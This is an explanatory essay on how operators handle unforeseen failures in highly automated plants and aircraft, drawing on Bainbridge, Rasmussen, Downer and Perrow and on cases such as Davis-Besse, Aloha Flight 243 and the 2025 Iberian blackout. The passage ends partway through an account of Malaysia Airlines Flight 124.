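# Operators and unforeseen failures in highly automated systems: why training by rules may not be enough

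## What work does automation leave to the operator?

Power stations, refineries and airliners run automatically most of the time, but each still has an operator (in an airliner, the pilot) who monitors the automated system and must step in when it fails. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since around 1980 whether anyone can do this job well. Part of that debate is about training. Operators mostly learn set responses to known emergencies, which may prepare them for the wrong events if the emergencies they face are ones nobody foresaw.

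### A night shift in Ohio

On 9 June 1985 the midnight shift took over at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant. *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, recounts the night from interviews with the crew. The handover was easy, with no tests under way and no changes planned. The reactor was running at 90 percent power, and nearly every major control station was in automatic mode. For an hour the operators checked panels and instruments. At 1:35 a.m. one of the two reactor operators was having a snack in the kitchen, the other was at a desk studying procedures for an examination, and the shift supervisor was doing paperwork in his office.

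Then one of the two main feedwater pumps tripped (shut itself off). These pumps supply the water that the plant's steam generators boil to carry heat away from the reactor. Thirty seconds later the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a shut-down core still produces heat, and within minutes the crew had lost every normal supply of water for removing it. Steam valves closed without the alarm the crew expected. One operator, trying to start the emergency pumps early, pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut both steam generators off from emergency water. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but by then both emergency pumps had tripped, and two valves that should have reopened stayed shut.

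By 1:44 the crew had run out of things to try from the control room. Equipment operators ran to locked rooms three levels down to restart the pumps by hand. The assistant shift supervisor went round the plant opening valves and fitting fuses to get a start-up pump running that had been out of service since January. Water began to reach a steam generator again at about 1:51. The event lasted roughly 30 minutes and included twelve malfunctions. The reactor coolant stayed below boiling by an adequate margin throughout. The NRC's original investigation, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), records several operator errors alongside the equipment failures.

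A control room is normally quiet until an alarm sounds. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes silence as the first thing a visitor notices. People watch diagrams of pipes and valves on a few screens, talk softly and occasionally change a value.

### Monitoring and take-over

Two years before that night, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of job is hard. A designer who regards people as unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", whether or not they suit people. Bainbridge sorts these tasks into two kinds: monitoring, which means watching that the automatic system works correctly, and take-over, which means assuming control or decision-making from the automation. In a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, Strauch, a retired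 US accident investigator, counts about 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016 and argues that the problems she described remain unsolved.

Operators cannot monitor reliably for long because their attention lapses. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

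The incident at Davis-Besse supports her claim, with one qualification. The assistant shift supervisor spotted the failing pump because he had just walked in and happened to be looking at a console. Three other people heard its turbine winding down, one of them from the kitchen. When the steam valves closed a minute later, the warning lights that the crew expected were off, and the shift supervisor found the fault only because he heard the safety valves lift a second time and knew from experience that this was unusual. The half-hour limit applies to watching one quiet display, and a crew that walks about and listens can notice faults in other ways, as long as the plant makes audible sounds.

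An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and reasoning skill to diagnose it, and Bainbridge expects both to decay with disuse. Even an operator who has kept both skills needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators in active control keep a running picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. This picture is far more useful than raw readings, but it takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

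The time available can be much shorter than that. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false values to other systems. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011). Two minutes after the first false values, the flight computers pitched the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. (This was an epistemic failure, one that follows from a false but reasonable belief built into a system's design or testing.) Operators in a nuclear plant may have even more information to deal with. A severe failure may cause 500 alarm indicators to change state in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two, according to a textbook estimate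 that Kluge repeats.

How much operators need an up-to-date mental picture of the process depends on how fast it moves. Bainbridge thinks such a picture would be useless for failures that unfold within a few seconds, where only an automatic response will work. Where operators can leave a process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. The difficult cases are processes that fall between these speeds and systems that operators can't simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight.

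Bainbridge's other objection is that even a fully attentive operator could not properly check the computer's decisions. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the job, it is hard to see why it should overrule the computer. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task", which seems too strong as a general rule. A pilot in level cruise does not need to redo the flight computer's arithmetic to know that a sudden dive is wrong. The objection is strongest where the operator has no independent evidence to compare with the computer's decision.

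### Three levels of behaviour

Bainbridge drew on a scheme that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out in full the same year in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Rasmussen distinguishes three levels at which people control what they do and illustrates them with a single flowmeter.

Skill-based behaviour is practised action without conscious thought. An operator who makes continuous corrections to keep a meter's needle on its set point is using the reading as a *signal*, a quantity to track. People usually cannot describe how they do this.

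In rule-based behaviour, the operator applies a stored rule to a recognised situation. The operator now takes the needle as a *sign*. With the valve shut, one reading means all is well and another means the meter needs recalibrating. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and the operator can normally state it.

In knowledge-based behaviour, a person has no rule that fits and reasons instead from a mental model, their working understanding of how the system behaves. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, for example, the operator has to work out what could physically produce that reading, such as a leak, and so uses the reading as a *symbol*, something to reason with.

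The Davis-Besse crew responded to one fault, failing feedwater, at roughly all three levels. When the first pump tripped, an operator ran to his station and immediately raised the speed of the second, which is close to skill-based behaviour. After the reactor shut down, his colleague carried out emergency steps he had memorised while the assistant shift supervisor read the written procedure aloud. This was clearly rule-based behaviour. Later, after both emergency pumps had failed, the assistant shift supervisor left the procedure book and eventually turned to the start-up pump. It had an electric motor, whereas the emergency pumps ran on steam from the generators that were boiling dry. Choosing it looks like knowledge-based behaviour, though the classification is approximate. Other operators had already walked through the steps for starting that pump, taking 15 to 20 minutes where he took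 about four. Rasmussen warns that the levels interact and are not alternatives.

People generally move up a level when the lower one stops working. If practised correction does not remove a deviation, the operator looks for a rule. If no rule matches the situation, or a rule does not have its usual effect, the operator has to reason. Practice has the opposite effect, turning deliberate steps into habit, although Bainbridge adds that an uncertain environment can force even a practised person to think again.

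Operators can fail to move from following rules to reasoning, and Rasmussen shows how with testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One of them told Congress that he had taken a high level reading in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates reactor pressure, to mean too much water in the system. He had interpreted the gauge using an emergency procedure written for the accidents its authors had anticipated. A colleague said that the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow when the right one had never been written. Operators have an interest in blaming the procedures after an accident, but the mechanism is believable because a reading looks the same whether it calls for a rule or for reasoning.

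Operators can also fail to use a rule because its cue is hard to see. Once both steam generators were "dry", the procedure at Davis-Besse required a drastic form of cooling, in which operators inject water directly into the reactor system and vent it through a relief valve. Dry could mean a level below 8 inches, which the crew had to read off an indicator that ran from 0 to 250. The display system meant to supply such critical data was out of order. The NRC reports that the operators therefore did not know this condition had been met. The shift supervisor was also reluctant to use this form of cooling, because venting would release radioactive coolant inside the containment building and close the plant for days. Better reasoning might have helped him, and a better gauge would have helped too.

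### Two kinds of training

Rule-based training teaches set responses to recognised situations through procedures, checklists and rehearsed scenarios. The Davis-Besse operator had memorised the steps to follow after a shutdown through this kind of training. His colleague had also learned from it the habit of manually tripping any system that he felt was about to trip by itself, and was acting on that habit when he pressed the wrong buttons.

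System-knowledge training teaches how the system works, so that the operator can work out a response. An operator with this training would know that a steam-driven emergency pump depends on the steam generator it is supposed to refill, and could predict what happens when the generator runs dry.

Real training programmes mix drill and problem-solving. An instructor can use the same simulator to repeat a familiar accident until the trainee's response is automatic, or to present a fault the trainee has never seen and ask for an explanation. Bainbridge objects that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so an operator who has learned only to follow them is poorly prepared for situations they don't cover.

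### The argument in four steps

The Macroresilience blog essay *People Make Poor Monitors For Computers* (2011) combines these ideas into one argument, drawing heavily on the psychologist James Reason's book *Human Error*. With the point about training made explicit, the argument consists of four claims, any of which could prove false.

1. The failures that still reach the operator are mostly ones the designers did not foresee. Reason's thought is that designers can provide an automatic safety device for a failure they foresee, which leaves people to handle the "non-design" emergencies. Davis-Besse fits only in part. The main pumps had been giving trouble since April, and at least three of the twelve malfunctions had happened before. The surprise was so many at once.

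2. Handling such failures demands knowledge-based behaviour. The Qantas crew of 2008 are a reason for doubt. They diverted and landed safely, and the ATSB judged their responses timely and appropriate, although investigators never established exactly what had triggered the false data. In 2010 another Qantas crew, on an Airbus A380 with an exploded engine, worked through nearly 60 checklists and got down safely, with two extra pilots on hand to help.

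3. Automation erodes the operator's capacity for knowledge-based behaviour. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) puts this at its most extreme: the operator of a system that almost never fails never rises above the level of a novice. Evidence that pilots or plant operators lose their manual touch would not be enough to establish it, since reasoning may decay differently.

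4. Rule-based training does not restore that capacity. Testing this requires a comparison of people trained in different ways on faults that none of them has practised.

If all four hold, the case for more system-knowledge training is good but still incomplete. Reason also thought people are not especially good at knowledge-based reasoning in an emergency, because under stress they fall back on stored routines. An operator might learn the system thoroughly and still be unable to use that understanding in the few minutes when it is needed.

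## When is a failure epistemic rather than random?

A failure is random when designers know what kind of failure to expect and can estimate its rate, even if they can't predict when it will happen. For example, they know that pumps wear out and can estimate how often from experience with similar pumps, but they can't say which pump will stop on which night. An epistemic failure results from a false belief, and nobody can estimate its rate beforehand because nobody yet knows that the belief is false.

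Epistemic failures are harder for operators to handle than random ones because the people who write procedures and training usually share the designers' beliefs. *When Failure is an Option*, by the sociologist Downer (2009), describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that the industry taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault, which in this case was the wrong diagnosis. Nobody had thought of volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta. If one engine had simply worn out, the crew would have had three others and a rehearsed response.

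### Why a well-made test can mislead

Engineers run tests partly to catch their own false beliefs. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) explains how even a careful test can miss them.

A safety test has to reproduce everything in the real world that could change the result. But the list of things that might matter is endless, and testers can control only a limited number of them, so they choose the ones they already believe are important. A test of one belief therefore relies on other beliefs, and testing those would rely on still more. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

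Downer illustrates epistemic failure with a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first laboratory tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil with wheat, the wheat died within two weeks. Other scientists attacked the lead researcher's wider warnings, and she withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. Still, the agency's testers had followed the proper protocol, which left out the organisms that mattered.

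If a flawed design can pass careful tests, some accidents will result from false beliefs that experts had good reason to hold. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls these epistemic accidents and argues that no amount of diligence will prevent them all.

This is a good argument that epistemic accidents exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Downer himself thinks they are a small share of all accidents, many or most of which come from avoidable organisational errors. Some historians of engineering find the worry academic, since most machines work most of the time. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) replies that small doubts become important when engineers claim extreme reliability. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a test left out something fatal. That hardly affects a claim that a machine fails once in a hundred hours, but it leaves little reason to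 trust a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main case is an accident on 28 April 1988. An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away behind the cabin door. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, overboard. Eight other people suffered serious injuries. The captain took the controls, made an emergency descent and landed on Maui.

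The weak point was the joint where one sheet of aluminium skin overlaps the next. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains how it failed. On early 737s, Boeing relied on glue to carry the load across the joint, with three rows of rivets as fasteners. Workers had to keep the glue at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use. Condensation or early curing spoiled some joints, and moisture then got in and corroded the metal. Where the glue failed, the rivets took the load. Their holes had a sharp edge that concentrated the stress, so small cracks started at many neighbouring rivets. Such cracks are hard to find and can suddenly join into a long one.

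Boeing's engineers believed that any tear in the fuselage skin would stop early. They had divided the fuselage into panels about 10 inches square, bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn, so that the skin would flap open and let the air escape without damaging the rest of the structure. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped as predicted. It also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

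The aircraft that failed had made only 89,680 flights, but it was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air with badly glued joints, whereas the test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. Downer points out that the engineers had concentrated on pressure cycles because they believed cycles determined fatigue. They were also confident that the tear straps would make any serious crack flap open and be obvious, so a programme of extra checks for older 737s left out the thin fuselage skin.

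So far the accident fits Downer's definition well. But US investigators put most of the blame on the airline. The national accident board (NTSB)'s summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the maintenance programme's failure to detect the loose joints and fatigue damage.

There were many warning signs before the accident. Reports of corrosion in these joints began in 1970, and Boeing dropped the design two years later. By 1987 cracks had appeared in service at several joints, including the one directly across the fuselage from the joint that failed on Flight 243. Boeing issued an alert bulletin covering all the joints at risk, but the FAA made inspection compulsory at only one pair, partly because of the amount of work involved. Aloha's short flights put its planes through pressure cycles at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed, and investigators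 found cracks even at a joint the airline had already inspected and repaired. Almost every 737 in its fleet had visible damage along the joints, such as bulging skin and popped rivets.

Test results and years of service supported the belief that a tear would stop at the straps. By 1988 there was much less reason to believe that inspectors would find the cracks in time, since Boeing had already told the airline that its most heavily used 737s were deteriorating. Downer argues that the warning signs look clear only in hindsight, and the FAA agrees that the industry knew the history of these joints without fully understanding what it implied. But following Boeing's bulletin didn't require a new theory of metal fatigue, so Aloha 243 was probably an epistemic failure that competent maintenance would have caught.

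### Normal accidents

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, described a different kind of unavoidable accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Any large plant has a few things wrong with it at any time, such as a stuck valve or a blown fuse. Each is harmless alone and too ordinary to count as a warning. But among millions of interacting parts, some very improbable combination of faults will eventually occur. Perrow expects this most in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways people can't easily see, and tightly coupled, so that one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. By "normal" he means inevitable, and he doesn't think such accidents are common.

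Downer's standard example is Three Mile Island. In his retelling, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown the operators this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light was wrong. Engineers learned nothing new about valves or lights from these failures.

In a normal accident, people understand each part correctly but are surprised by how the parts combine. An epistemic accident can come from a single part if engineers have a false belief about it. The same normal accident will almost never happen twice, but an epistemic one is likely to recur until somebody corrects the belief. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other in 1954 because stress concentrated at the corners of their windows. Investigators couldn't work out the cause from the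 first wreck, which had fallen into the sea.

Real accidents can be partly random and partly epistemic. Davis-Besse, with its twelve malfunctions, looks like a near miss of the kind Perrow describes. Three Mile Island fits his theory less well than he suggests, because the operator who misread the pressurizer level had a false belief about what the reading meant, and another crew with the same procedure could easily have made the same mistake.

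### When the spare has the same fault

Safety engineers make a similar distinction for practical reasons. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from physical deterioration and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic failures follow predictably from a specific cause, and engineers can remove them only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures but limit systematic ones mostly through disciplined working methods.

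Most epistemic failures would count as systematic, though Aloha is a borderline case because metal fatigue is a form of wear. Many systematic failures are not epistemic. For example, a programmer's careless slip is systematic but doesn't involve a reasonable belief.

A spare part protects a system when the first part wears out, but not when both parts share a design error. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had produced a number too big for the system to handle, and the computer shut down. The identical backup computer shut down for the same reason, within milliseconds.

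An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a protection system has two independent channels, either of which can do the whole job, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Suppose both channels contain the same design error, and the conditions that trigger it arise once in a million hours. The total risk rises to about 1.01 in a million per hour, roughly a hundred times the original figure, and the shared error accounts for 99 percent of it. Adding a third channel of the same design reduces the chance that all the channels fail independently to 1 in a trillion. But the total falls only from 1.01 to 1.00 in a million, because the third channel has the design error too.

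Engineers try to avoid shared errors by building the channels differently, for example by giving them to separate teams or using different programming languages. Experiments that Downer cites suggest this makes systems safer, but less so than full independence would. Teams with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs. Even different designs can have the same limits. For example, a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to swallow birds under 4 pounds. Separate systems can also fail together because they are close to each other. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid.

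Learned AI models have this problem in an extreme form. A model consists of numbers that developers adjust through training. These numbers don't wear out, although the computer running the model can, and they are the same in every copy, so a second copy given the same input will tend to repeat the first one's mistake. Developers learn how a model behaves largely by testing it on sample inputs. To estimate its error rate much as they would for a part that wears out, they have to assume that those samples resemble what users will give it. If that assumption is wrong, the model may have epistemic failures, which developers had no reason to expect from the tests.

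### How long would a test have to run?

Testing a complete system for long enough should, in principle, expose a shared error, but for the most critical systems this would take far too long. The FAA, for example, requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would survive it only 5 percent of the time:

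e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3 billion hours

Three billion hours of testing is about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand systems side by side would still take 342 years. Downer, citing the computer scientist John Rushby, gives a lower figure of one billion hours, or about 114,000 years. But a system that fails once per billion hours on average would have a 37 percent chance of passing that shorter test by luck.

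Regulators therefore test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities, as in the two-channel example, which requires assuming that the parts fail independently. They also have to assume that test conditions match real ones. Boeing could have run tests for three billion hours in a dry laboratory and still learned little about how its aircraft would hold up in Hawaii's humid air.

Yet most airliners are about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers hardly ever build a truly new one. They change designs slowly, fly them for millions of hours and investigate crashes exhaustively, so engineers find their false beliefs one at a time and correct them. Concorde broke with this tradition and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period. One crash is consistent with his account but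 is weak evidence for it. If he is right, operators of long-established designs should meet fewer epistemic failures than operators of new ones.

### Hindsight and Fukushima

Downer counts an accident as epistemic only if the belief that turned out to be false was reasonable before the event. Without this requirement, every accident would be epistemic and the term would be useless, because investigators can always find some false belief, even if it was only the belief that nothing would go wrong. Downer admits that he has no simple rule for deciding whether a belief was reasonable, and that people could use the idea to escape blame.

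The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is hard to classify. In March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's flood defences. The designers had built them to withstand the largest tsunami they thought possible, which they calculated from the largest earthquake they expected off that coast. Regulators assessed the defences with models that used the same earthquake assumption, so their checks could not reveal the error. Downer argues that the designers had used the best seismology of their day, which would make the accident at least partly epistemic. But he concedes in a footnote that the science had arguably moved on by 2011, and that the case for calling the accident epistemic is weaker if the plant's owners should have kept up with it and rebuilt their defences.

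A belief can be reasonable when engineers first design a plant and careless decades later, so it helps to ask when contrary evidence reached somebody who could act on it. This is easier to answer in hindsight, because engineers on any large project have doubts and disagreements, and many of these are not followed by a failure. To judge fairly how clear a warning was, researchers would need to collect warnings before anyone knew the outcome and count how many preceded a failure.

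### Unforeseen and unfamiliar

A failure is unfamiliar if it is new to the operator, whether or not the designers foresaw it. When the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost their airspeed readings in 2009, for instance, a procedure for that failure already existed.

An epistemic failure in the structure does not necessarily call for much knowledge-based behaviour in the cockpit. The cracks on the Aloha 737 joined up in a way that its designers had not foreseen, but people at the airline saw the signs of damage every day. The accident board concluded that pilots and maintenance staff had come to accept corrosion as normal. The pilots' task was also partly familiar. Nobody had trained these two to fly without part of the roof, but airline crews practise emergency descents for a loss of cabin pressure, whatever the cause.

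An airline can prepare its pilots for a foreseen but unfamiliar failure by adding it to their simulator sessions. Pilots can't rehearse a failure that nobody has thought of, but they can practise responses that work for many causes. Researchers who study training have a similar problem, because they can only simulate faults they have thought of. Their experiments can show how people handle unfamiliar failures, but applying the results to unforeseen ones assumes that people handle both in much the same way.

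## Why are the failures that reach the operator so often unforeseen?

Designers foresee most of what goes wrong in a mature plant, such as pumps tripping, valves sticking and sensors drifting, and have a response ready for each. Unforeseen failures still make up a large part of what operators deal with, possibly because automation removes most of the foreseen ones before operators see them. Designers also protect least against failures they think unlikely, and safeguards can hide faults until several have built up.

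### Automation as a filter

Automation can raise the share of unforeseen failures without causing a single one. Imagine a plant with 1,000 disturbances a year. Its designers foresaw 950 of them and built automatic responses that work 99 percent of the time. They did not foresee the other 50, but the automation copes with 20 percent of those anyway, because some of them happen to set off a response meant for something else. The operator has to deal with the rest:

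950 × 0.01 = 9.5 foreseen disturbances

50 × 0.80 = 40 unforeseen disturbances

Automation reduces the number of failures the operator handles from 1,000 to about 50, but it raises the share that are unforeseen from 5 percent to about 81 percent.

By most measures this is a great improvement. The operator even meets ten fewer unforeseen disturbances. But a crew that used to handle about 18 foreseen disturbances a week now handles one every five or six weeks, so it loses most of its practice.

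The result depends on how much better automation is at stopping foreseen disturbances than unforeseen ones. Here 80 percent of the unforeseen ones get through and 1 percent of the foreseen ones, so automation multiplies the odds that a given case is unforeseen by 80, from 1 to 19 up to 80 to 19. With these absorption rates, unforeseen cases are the majority whenever they make up more than about 1 in 81 of all disturbances. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

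| Change to the example | Foreseen cases reaching the operator | Unforeseen cases reaching the operator | Unforeseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
| Automation absorbs 90% of foreseen disturbances | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| Automation absorbs 99.9% of foreseen disturbances | About 1 | 40 | 98% |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 disturbances are unforeseen | About 10 | 4 | 29% |

The number of unforeseen disturbances depends partly on the age of the design, as Downer's account of airliners suggests, and partly on the surroundings. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) use the distinction between closed and open systems. A lift is fairly closed because it moves in an empty shaft and opens its doors only at certain floors, so its designers can list nearly everything that might happen to it. A car in street traffic is in an open system, and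 its designers can't make such a list. Some closed systems need no operator. For instance, the computers that control aircraft engines are so reliable that pilots could not make flying safer by controlling the engines directly.

### Protection goes where designers expect trouble

The example treats all foreseen disturbances alike, but designers have limited resources and devote more of them to some disturbances than to others. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle studied what happens when designers allocate those resources as efficiently as possible.

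Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with a forest planted on a square grid. A spark ignites the tree it hits, and the fire burns every connected tree until it reaches a gap. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and leaves gaps as firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best layouts have many small plots where sparks are common and a few very large ones where sparks are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, they found layouts in which trees still covered more than 90 percent of the sites after an average spark. Most fires in such a forest are small, and the big ones start where the designer put the fewest firebreaks.

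Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a simpler version that does without a map. The designer has a list of possible events. Each has a probability p, receives an amount of protection r and causes a loss l. The designer wants to minimise the average loss

p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + p₃l₃ + …

while keeping total protection, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, within a fixed budget. Loss falls as a power of protection. In the simplest case it is inversely proportional, so l = c/r for some constant c. (Their formula also subtracts a constant, so that full protection brings the loss to zero. This matters only for small losses.)

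Giving a little more protection to an event reduces the average loss by about pc/r² for each unit added. If this saving were bigger for one event than for another, the designer could do better by moving some protection across. In the best plan the savings are therefore equal:

p₁/r₁² = p₂/r₂², which gives r₁/r₂ = √(p₁/p₂)

So an event 10,000 times rarer than another gets a hundredth of the protection and causes 100 times the loss when it happens. This allocation is the best possible, given the budget. The rare event adds only a hundredth as much to the average loss as the common one does. But a hundred different events of the same rarity would together add as much as the common one, and each would cause a large loss of a kind that people had almost never seen.

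The plan depends on the designers' estimates of how often each event will happen. Suppose they expect 10,000 common events for every rare one and have 101 units of protection. They give 100 units to the common event and 1 to the rare one. If each common event then causes a loss of 1 and each rare event a loss of 100, the expected total is 10,100. If the rare event instead happens 100 times over the same period, the total is 20,000. Designers who had known the true rate would have given the rare event about 9 units and kept the total to about 12,000. An event that isn't on their list gets no protection, and the loss is limited only by the size of the system.

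The designed forest is fragile in the same way. When Carlson and Doyle let sparks fall evenly on a layout designed for sparks that cluster in one area, large fires became more frequent than small ones. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let a fire through. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but it loses far more trees even when nothing unexpected happens.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not represent any specific system. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critique, points out that they obtain a power law for the sizes of failures only by assuming other power laws. The square-root rule likewise depends on assumptions about how fast extra protection reduces loss and what designers are trying to minimise. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the exact pattern varies with the objective and the constraints. If designers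 minimise probability times the *square* of the loss, for example, the event that is 10,000 times rarer gets about 1/22 of the protection and causes about 22 times the loss. Regulators of nuclear plants and airliners worry more about one disaster than about many small losses, so the square-root rule probably underestimates the protection rare events get in those systems.

A different kind of mathematics gives some support to the general idea. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence of a trade-off between performance and robustness in networks where effects are proportional to causes. Such a network can respond efficiently or tolerate changes in its own connections, but it can't be the best at both.

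Under this model, the events most likely to need an operator's help are ones that designers thought rare. Designers foresee many of these events, but operators may still be unprepared for them, because simulator time is limited too and instructors have good reason to spend it on more likely events.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Engineers had designed the two countries' automatic defences against a grid collapse mainly for a shortage of generation, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the official report. A shortage makes the grid's frequency drop, and the defences respond by cutting off some customers. That day, the voltage rose rapidly instead.

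Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it only in proportion to the electricity they were producing, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Generators also disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high. They then absorb no reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

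In the half-hour before the blackout, there were two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the network. Grid operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. While the voltage was low during the swings, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. By 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch the rest in by hand.

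The operators had almost no time to respond. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence to the second. At 12:32:57 the Spanish grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and a second after that 928 more across several provinces. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. The automatic defences cut off customers as designed, but this could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

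ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections. Many of the weaknesses behind this new sequence were not themselves new. The expert panel found that the root causes closely resembled those of a grid failure in south-east Europe in 2024. Spanish rules also let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage. Anyone who compared the two rules could have seen that there might be no margin. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the panel called the event a "perfect storm of multiple factors", which sounds more like one of Perrow's normal accidents than a failure caused by a single false belief.

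The operators faced a failure mechanism that their defences weren't built for, but the blackout is weak evidence that better reasoning would have helped them. No one could have diagnosed the cascade and acted in 24 seconds. If understanding could have helped, it would have been earlier, when they were choosing how to stop the swings. The panel recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors.

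### Faults that safeguards hide

Engineers protect hazardous systems with several successive barriers, called defence in depth, so that no single fault causes an accident. Rasmussen called the danger in this "the fallacy of defence in depth". Macroresilience quotes Reason's explanation that people work very reliably when they can see and correct their mistakes at once, but in a well-defended system a single fault often has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it. Faults build up, and the chance that several will coincide rises drastically.

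Leaving a failed part in place for years can greatly increase the chance that its backup will fail too. Suppose a device has two sensors and needs only one, and each sensor fails on average once in ten years. If a mechanic replaces a failed sensor within a day, the chance that the other fails in the meantime is about 1 in 3,650. If the failed sensor stays in place for four years, the chance is about 33 percent.

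A failed sensor stayed in place for four years on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. On 1 August 2005, the aircraft was flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur as Flight 124. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) describes what happened about 18 minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 36,500 feet. The crew saw a low-airspeed warning. The airspeed display then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and to stalling at the same time. The nose pitched up to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots.

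The false data came from a unit containing six accelerometers, which measure the aircraft's motion. Number 5 had failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one read high. The unit stopped using it and carried on with the others, as designed. However, because of a software error, the part of the software that supplied the flight controls no longer took account of the old failure after someone switched the power off and on. This did no harm until number 6 failed, about a second before the upset. The software correctly excluded number 6 but started using number 5 again.

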